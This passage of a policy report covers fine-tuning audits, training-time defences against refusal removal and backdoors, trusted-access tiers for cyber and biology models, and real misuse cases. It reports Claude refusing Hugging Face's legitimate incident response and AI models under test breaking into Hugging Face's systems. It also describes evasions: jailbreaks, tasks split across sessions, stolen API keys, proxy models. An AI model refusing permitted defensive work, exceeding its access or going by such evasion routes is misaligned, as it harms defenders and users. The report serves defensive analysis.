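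A model near the threshold can pass by chance. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than 10 bad answers. A model that would give bad answers 12% of the time in the long run should fail, but it would pass about a third of the time. If the provider drew fresh questions each time, a customer who submitted the model three times would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. The provider should count repeated attempts and look at their results together.

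Egler and colleagues tried a more flexible test, giving an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. If something in the data looked suspicious, the agent could design its own questions to check it. With its best set of tools, it detected 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. With access to the data alone, it detected 23.1% at the same false-positive rate.

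The 1% false-positive rate is rough because it reflects a single wrong flag in 100 audits of only five harmless models. At that rate, if 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about six and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. Staff could feasibly review those 106 jobs, and customers can usually wait a day for a tuned model more easily than for an answer in a chat.

Finally, providers can monitor use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes separate classifiers that rate the risk of requests to GPT-5 and later models. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI first returns errors and a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access. Customers can attach an anonymous code for each of their users to requests, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company, but these codes are optional. Someone who needs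 only a few answers may also get them before the seven days are up.

The main advantage of monitoring is that fine-tuning doesn't change the classifiers, so they work just as well when the tuned model no longer refuses any requests. However, OpenAI describes this monitoring for GPT-5 and later, while its fine-tuning service is limited to older models, so customers' tuned models may not get the same protection.

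### Defences built into the training

Researchers have also tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Li and colleagues sort these defences by whether they act before, during or after the customer fine-tunes the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, groups them in much the same way.

Defences applied beforehand often rehearse an attack. One called TAR, which *TamperBench* describes, looks for weights that stay safe after simulated training on harmful data. Its aim is roughly

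$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(A_k(\theta)\big)$$

where $A_k(\theta)$ is the model after $k$ steps of simulated attack, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high when that model behaves unsafely. The formula offers no guarantee about an attacker who trains for more than $k$ steps.

Defences that work during training seem better at preventing accidental damage to a model's refusals than at stopping deliberate attacks. SaLoRA, one such defence, limits training to changes that should leave refusals intact. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained with it on harmless data refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, models trained with SaLoRA complied with 84% to 88% of harmful requests, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinarily trained models. Another defence, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's examples and on safety examples. When about a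 tenth of the data was harmful, it reduced the share of harmful answers by 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

Repairs made after fine-tuning are no more dependable. Antidote removes the weights it identifies as harmful, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes it as restoring safety with minimal loss of usefulness. Li and colleagues tested it against a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger's success rate fell from 84% to 44% on one model, but it barely changed or rose slightly on three others and rose from 64% to 98% on the fifth.

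That was one of five experiments in which Li and colleagues tested a defence from one phase against an attack from another. They concluded that such defences rarely generalise. In the clearest failure, they attacked three models after preparing them with three different defences. The attack succeeded every time in 24 of 27 measurements and 98% of the time in the other three.

That attack required direct access to the weights, which API customers don't have, so the results apply more to open-weight models than to hosted ones. The models were also far smaller than most commercial ones, and the results varied by model family, with no steady trend by size. The experiments still give providers good reason not to treat one safety measure at one stage as a substitute for the others.

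### How open-weight models differ

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machines can skip every check described above. They can also keep training until a built-in defence fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveys 15 recent defences and tests six of them on four open-weight models by continuing the same attack for three passes through the data. In most cases this removed the protection. One defence still worked on one model, and some attacks restored harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general ability.

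A defence that fails under longer training may still be useful on a hosted service, because the provider decides how long training lasts. But the limit has to apply across jobs. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so a cap on each job would not limit total training.

Stanford HAI argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. Fine-tuning can remove a closed model's refusals, as it can an open model's, but a provider that monitors use can still notice a dangerous tuned model and withdraw it. The provider loses much of that advantage under Together AI's arrangement, where the customer writes the training procedure and owns the model.

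### When hosted fine-tuning is defensible

The evidence that built-in defences work is weak, so a provider should assume some tuned models will lose their refusals. Whether to offer fine-tuning then depends on what the model could do without refusals. If it would help an attacker no more than existing open-weight models do, data screening, a test after training and ordinary monitoring are probably enough. Refusing to tune such a model would inconvenience honest customers and barely slow attackers, who could use an open-weight model instead.

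A model much more capable than the open ones needs much more protection. Its provider should vet customers, audit each tuned model before release, and monitor requests and answers with separate classifiers at least as strict as those for the original model. Each safeguard can catch some of what the others miss. If an audit missed 44% of malicious jobs and monitoring later caught 80% of those, about 9% of malicious jobs would escape both. The real figure could be higher, because whatever hides a problem from the audit may also hide it from monitoring.

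The provider should also add its own refusal examples to every job, so that the loss includes a penalty for forgetting them:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda L_{\text{refusal}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects refusals more strongly but can bring back the excessive caution that a customer such as the poison control centre wanted to remove. For vetted customers like this, the provider could choose refusal examples from outside the customer's field and rely more on monitoring within it.

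A provider should audit fine-tuned models more than once. Because it still holds the tuned weights, it can retest all its customers' models when researchers discover a new attack, and switch off the ones that fail.

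## How do trusted-access programmes decide who gets the strongest capabilities?

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for computer security and for biology. Both companies judge applicants mainly on their identity, their work and how well they protect their accounts, and ask for more evidence as the capabilities become more dangerous. The companies make most of these decisions themselves, though the US government helps to review applications for Anthropic's top security tier.

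### One model with different safeguards

The public and restricted versions are often the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can buy, as the same model. Their test scores differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene, and the difference was less than a percentage point on a set of scientific research tasks. The safeguards matter in security and biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model passed some high-risk requests in those fields to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

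This design depends heavily on the public version's safeguards, because someone who fails the vetting for Mythos can try to trick Fable into doing the same work. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might refuse some legitimate security work. Blocking too much is easier than blocking precisely, which probably explains how the company could release the model so soon.

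A provider can loosen a model's restrictions by switching off the separate classifiers that screen requests, or by training a version that refuses less. OpenAI does both in Daybreak, its programme for security work. In August 2026 it gave the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual classifiers. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work.

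OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares three levels of access on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue switches off the classifiers that block requests, but this made almost no difference here because Sol's own training still made it refuse. Blue helps more with ordinary defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

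### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

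OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that material from the test had entered the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The benchmark scores are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't show what a member of the public could get from the model.

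The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for weaknesses and help fix them, but it blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI tested the refusals with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to do what it has been trained to refuse. Astra, the newer model, refused 91.5% of the disallowed security requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many (8.5% against 41%).

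At a failure rate of 8.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. With Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that works once will often work again. But the 8.5% figure seems to describe only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers and watches for suspicious patterns across conversations, so repeated attempts give it more chances to detect the attacker.

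OpenAI has also created a tier below the public one, in which Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Neither of OpenAI's launch posts explains how it makes this assessment or how an account's owner could contest it.

At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's full security abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies already in Daybreak, and that OpenAI declined to name them. The company said it would extend this access to Daybreak Blue once it was confident it had set the safeguards correctly. Its published rules show that Blue users were still waiting in late November.

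| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user therefore has to choose between Astra, which is more capable but has the same restrictions for them as for anyone else, and an older model that fulfils more of their requests.

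### Getting in

Anthropic began by choosing partners itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, which aims to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. For most of these, it estimated that a major attack on the partner's software could affect more than 100 million people.

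In October Anthropic began accepting applications for access to its Mythos models through a programme with three tiers, and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. The middle tier allows *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
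|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | High-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| What applicants must show | Identity and a description of their work | Also a record of such work, and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and why the middle tier isn't enough |
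| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

An established testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two testers with certificates in offensive security and provide proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

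OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves the person logging in is the account's owner. OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, which leaves it a lot of discretion. In April 2026, according to TestingCatalog, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. That was far more people than Anthropic was admitting to Mythos at the time, although OpenAI's lower tier gives users much less than Mythos does.

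### Staying in

Both companies allow security work only on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and both forbid reselling access. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails) and physical damage. A security firm that wants to use the model on a client's behalf needs a second approval. In the simplest arrangement, the client receives a report that the firm's staff have checked and never sees the model's raw output.

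These rules depend on someone being able to see what users do. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, but it keeps nothing from some exempt organisations. Automatic checks could still stop a request from those organisations as it happens, but investigators would have much less evidence if they learned of an attack a month later. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its checks on records in the customer's own storage.

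Members have to renew their credentials more than their membership. Under Anthropic's rules, Defense Access users' API keys last at most seven days, and from 15 December 2026 these users won't be allowed API keys at all. Organisations in the two higher tiers that use Anthropic's own API console must already turn API keys off. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to get a physical key or lose access. These measures limit how long a stolen login is useful, but they don't show whether a company has been sold or its testing team has left since it passed the review. Anthropic could reasonably ask for the evidence again every year.

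Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the API console automatically loses access to the programme in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

### Programmes for biology

In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, and at first offered it only to selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that applicants had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security and governance. The worry was that someone could use such a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update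 to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biological work. Applicants have to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. For its research institution programme, OpenAI also considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to biologists through its own life sciences programme. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

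Vetting is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A security tester can show that a job is legitimate by producing written permission from the system's owner, but nobody can give permission for an experiment that might endanger everyone. The provider therefore has to judge the institution's competence and its oversight of the work, which favours established laboratories over people working outside them.

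### How outsiders get past the vetting

At least one group of outsiders has gained access to a restricted model. A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the incident. One member had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services.

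The group reportedly made no attacks with the model. The group had been using Mythos continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, about two weeks after launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and, according to Tech Brew (2026), had found no evidence that the incident affected its own systems. Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the intrusion from someone else, which would make its later statement that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos less reassuring.

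Closer scrutiny of the partners would not have prevented this, because the group never applied to join. Anthropic now requires organisations in its two higher tiers to use devices they control, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks. These rules apply to customers, but the weak point in April was one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies. A rough calculation supports him. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of having their login stolen in a year, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance of at least one theft. Across 200 such organisations, the chance is over 99%. Physical keys reduce the risk for each person, but a large programme should still expect an occasional intruder and have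 a way to detect one. Lindner also thought that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was the Discord group's success.

An approved employee who turns to crime is harder to stop than someone who steals an account, because the employee's login, device and employer are all genuine. A background check can find past convictions but can't predict future crimes. Limiting the number of users helps a little, and so does keeping logs, because employees who know that the provider keeps records have more to lose. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

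Legitimate institutions can also have harmful aims. An intelligence agency may defend its own country's networks and break into others'. It can pass any identity check, and its government can authorise the attacks. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* addresses part of this problem in its reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Yet it also accepts applications from government red teams (staff who attack their own side's systems to test them). It reviews its top tier with the US government, and a company that depends on a government's cooperation is poorly placed to refuse that government's agencies.

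### Who is left out

The case for selecting users is that some defenders can do far more good than others. A hospital can't repair its computers' operating system, but the company that makes it can, and every hospital then benefits from the update. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so giving the model to thousands more people who only look for flaws might have added to the backlog.

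Even so, many people who defend systems have had to wait for access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had roughly 200 partners, at most a thousandth of that number. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. Tech Brew noted that the Discord group had gained access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

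Exclusion can hinder a company that is under attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused because the work looked like an attack, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model. Even the two-day target for Anthropic's lowest tier would be too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder, so defenders need approval before an attack. Small organisations without security staff are the least likely to have applied.

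Independent researchers can't apply for either company's more powerful tiers, however skilled they are. A newly founded testing firm has to wait a year for Anthropic's middle tier unless it already has a recognised credential.

Whole countries may also be left out. DW reported that when the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June, after forcing its withdrawal, only selected US organisations got it back at first. Wondrasek, in *Anthropic’s Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*, writes that the European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the abilities that justify restricting a model are also the ones allied countries need to defend themselves. It asks developers to set up schemes that prioritise allies' security agencies, operators of essential services and teams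 that respond to attacks.

Commercial interests complicate the choice of who gets access. OpenAI regards security sales as a critical source of revenue, and Axios observed that selective access lets both companies sell abilities they consider too dangerous for the public. A company has reason to favour large customers, who are also the easiest to verify, and to admit more of them than is prudent.

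### Could the selection be fairer?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will admit more defenders over time. Anthropic went from about 50 partners in April to an application process open to individuals in October, and OpenAI took less than five months to open GPT-Rosalind to organisations worldwide. But in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and a small organisation that gets access after that will have had no head start over attackers.

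A provider can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products, and has promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Sharing results in this way could reach far more people than vetting will. It is less useful to a researcher with an unusual question, and a detailed description of a flaw can help an attacker who has obtained someone else's code.

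*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) argued that companies should publish how they decide who gets access. It criticised access decisions as ad hoc and opaque, and noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining "trusted". It proposed that companies test what each kind of user can do with each kind of access, and commit in advance to conditions for granting and revoking it. Anthropic's published evidence requirements and OpenAI's completion rates for each tier partly meet these proposals. Commitments on revocation are much weaker. Customers whose access can be revoked at a company's "sole discretion" know almost nothing about what would make them lose it. Outsiders also can't judge whether OpenAI chose its Astra testers well, because the testers are unnamed.

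A bigger change would be to move the decisions outside the companies. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing, though it didn't specifically offer to give up control over admissions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes basing access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, the organisation's responsibilities and the consequences of misuse, and making every use traceable to someone accountable. An outside body with such criteria could hear appeals and would have no sales to protect. It would also need people who understand the models and would have to decide quickly enough to help defenders.

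The membership of an independent body that decided access would matter as much as its independence. The US government already helps review Anthropic's top tier, so the company doesn't decide alone, but that doesn't reassure a French hospital or a Brazilian power company that suspects the US government of putting American organisations first. A body that included other governments would be fairer to them, but each government might press for its own agencies to be admitted, including those that carry out attacks as well as defend against them.

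## Do access tiers hinder people preparing attacks?

Access tiers make the strongest closed models harder for attackers to reach. They did much less to stop the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026, who used ordinary Claude models through stolen keys, resellers or regular subscriptions. Attackers can also download open-weight models, so restricting a capability mostly delays them until an open-weight model has it too.

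### Two meanings of attack staging

*Attack staging* can mean preparing an attack on an AI system, or using an AI system to prepare an attack on people or computer networks. The first meaning comes from *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

An attacker trying to get malicious software past a company's AI detector could keep sending it new versions until one got through, but the company might notice. A safer option for the attacker is to build a stand-in, a separate model that behaves like the detector, and experiment on that in private. According to MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, attackers can train a stand-in on similar data, copy the target through its API, or use a ready-made model.

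MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes a small-scale form of distillation, which can work even if the API returns only a verdict. The copy has to match the target model only on the question the attacker cares about, so training it probably takes far fewer requests than copying a chatbot's general abilities. Quotas and account checks may slow the data collection, but the attacker then experiments on the copy offline, where the provider can't see it. MITRE says this is why some attack staging is difficult to counter.

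Attackers can build a stand-in from public material without using the API. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* notes that such a model lets them develop attacks that would normally need more access than they have. For example, if the company built its detector on an open-weight model, attackers can download the same model. If the company publishes the detector's own weights, attackers can experiment on the original instead of a stand-in.

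The level of access affects how someone can use a model to attack people or networks. A chat window is enough for a person who wants advice or a convincing fake email. An API lets an attacker run unsupervised agents against hundreds of targets. Downloaded weights may belong to a weaker model, but the developer has no logs of their use and no account to close, and the attacker can train the model to stop refusing requests.

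### How attackers reached Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides distillation, it describes about three dozen cases of hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and risky biology. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The table lists some of the cases for which the company described the route.

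| Who | What for | How they reached Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Data theft and extortion | Their own accounts, then API keys stolen from victims |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Breaking into European political parties and exposing people linked to them | Stolen API keys |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Influence campaigns | Foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location |
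| One person in Bangladesh | Fake news for rural audiences | 29 accounts in rotation |
| A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | One subscription |
| An Iranian hacker | Malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran | Free accounts |
| Freelance engineers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Rented servers that hid their location |
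| A Chinese app studio | Dating apps on which most of the "people" were AI | Resellers |
| A bird flu researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve | Planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | A rented US server and an anonymous email address |

A stolen key gives the thief whatever access its owner had. The owner also pays for the attack and appears responsible for it. The activist ran the entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, and its traffic was mixed with the legitimate owners' traffic. In every case the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

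Several of the attackers needed only an ordinary subscription or a free account, so they didn't have to steal anything. They also didn't need the best model. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in network equipment, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). A tier that withholds only the strongest model does not affect work like this.

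A person planning an attack may need only a few answers, but many of these operations used Claude continuously. The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Heavy use gives a provider more to notice, but sometimes little time to act. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Claude's refusals helped most when people were open about what they wanted. Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from the Iranian hacker, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work into small pieces across separate sessions. A group in Yemen writing missile guidance software also split up its work this way, and hid what the software was for. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without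 success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, but banned users keep what the model has already produced for them. By then, the group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline. Mali's surveillance system ran on a local model, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development, but the system kept running.

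### Did safeguards keep attackers off Fable and Mythos?

None of the cases above involved Fable or Mythos, and only one distillation case in the whole report did. Anthropic points to the models' safeguards against hacking as an explanation, but others are possible.

One is that Fable only went on sale in June 2026, so attackers could have used it for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Several operations were over or under investigation before its release. For example, Anthropic observed the dating apps in April, and four of the five biology cases came to light in May.

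Fable's absence from the cases is good evidence for its safeguards only if it handled a large share of Claude's traffic. For a rough estimate, suppose that Fable was on sale for a third of the period, that it handled 10% of the traffic during that time, and that attackers chose models just as other customers did. It would then appear in about 3.3% of cases, and there would be a 30% chance that none of 36 independent cases involved it, even if it had no safeguards. If it had handled 40% of the traffic, that chance would be under 1%. The absence of Mythos is even weaker evidence, because it had few users and Anthropic had vetted them.

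Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. One reseller in the biology cases sent its customers' requests through a service that kept no data, which made their content hard to investigate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, adds that Anthropic can monitor only its own models, and that the most capable attackers may avoid them because they are monitored.

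The best evidence that safeguards hindered anyone comes from people who encountered them. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company's biology classifiers blocked the topic on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a better model would have given.

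The same classifiers had a different effect on a platform that resold AI access to virologists, some of them at military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. How much the refusals hindered these virologists depends on how good the competitor's model was. The same was true for Zhipu when it gave up on Fable.

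Some people also tried to break into the restricted tiers. A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to rob hotel booking sites attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, all of which failed. The Discord users who got into Mythos Preview in April had far less skill but knew someone at a contractor. These two cases suggest that restricted tiers are fairly hard to break into from outside and much easier with an insider's help.

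### Why Anthropic wants to vet biologists

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities in this field. Its argument depends on what a classifier can be used to determine from a request.

Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from information about known weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Those subjects are narrow enough for the classifier to recognise. But in two of the five cases, researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. Venoms and toxins also have medical uses. For example, doctors treat migraine with tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, which is extremely poisonous. A researcher looking for a painkiller and one looking for a poison might send the same request, so a classifier that blocks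 one also blocks the other.

Anthropic therefore wants to judge the person and the institution as well as the text, and to keep enough data to investigate later. In one case, a researcher asked Claude to describe a toxin vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme, a request that looks odd only when seen alongside the rest of the project.

The conclusion seems right about classifiers, but vetting has a similar weakness. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed that their work was defensive or basic research. They could have answered questions about their intentions honestly and still passed. A provider would have to find out what the institution meant to do with the results, and an AI company is poorly equipped to discover a state secret. Anthropic faced this difficulty with a grant application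 for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to use the research for a weapon.

Vetting by institution would also turn away many harmless people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five published cases meant any harm.

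### How much do models help?

Keeping a model from attackers is only as useful as the help it would have given them. In biology, the best experiment so far found that AI models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

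| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the core tasks is small enough to be due to chance, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI did get further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and participants who used them more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

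So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 87 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range from 45 to 155.

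In mid-2025, withholding the models would have prevented roughly those extra successes. The figure is a poor guide to late 2026, because models have improved a great deal and Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its current models would give meaningful help with dangerous work. The trial also supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. It tested novices, while the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

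Hacking requires no laboratory work, and an AI agent can do it directly on a computer, which may be why the effects are easier to see. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It blamed software originally written for authorised security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

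The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected services, but faster and at lower cost. Their activity was also conspicuous, so defenders could detect it easily. The security company Sophos similarly concluded in its *AI Security Report 2026* that AI was speeding up known kinds of attack and that there was little evidence of new ones.

Of the NCSC's two sources of AI, providers can act only against the resellers.

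### Attackers can download a model instead

Restricting a closed model is useful only while open-weight models are clearly worse at the thing the attacker needs.

That gap varies by task. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Lawfare reports that an independent evaluation found Kimi competitive with both on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. So the lead had shrunk to two months or less on structured tasks but was longer for finding and exploiting flaws.

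The estimates are looser for the abilities that Anthropic restricts in Mythos. In June, Anthropic forecast that others would catch up within six to 12 months, which implies a lead of about eight to 14 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. That forecast was not specifically about open models. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. It would be reasonable to plan for a gap of months rather than years.

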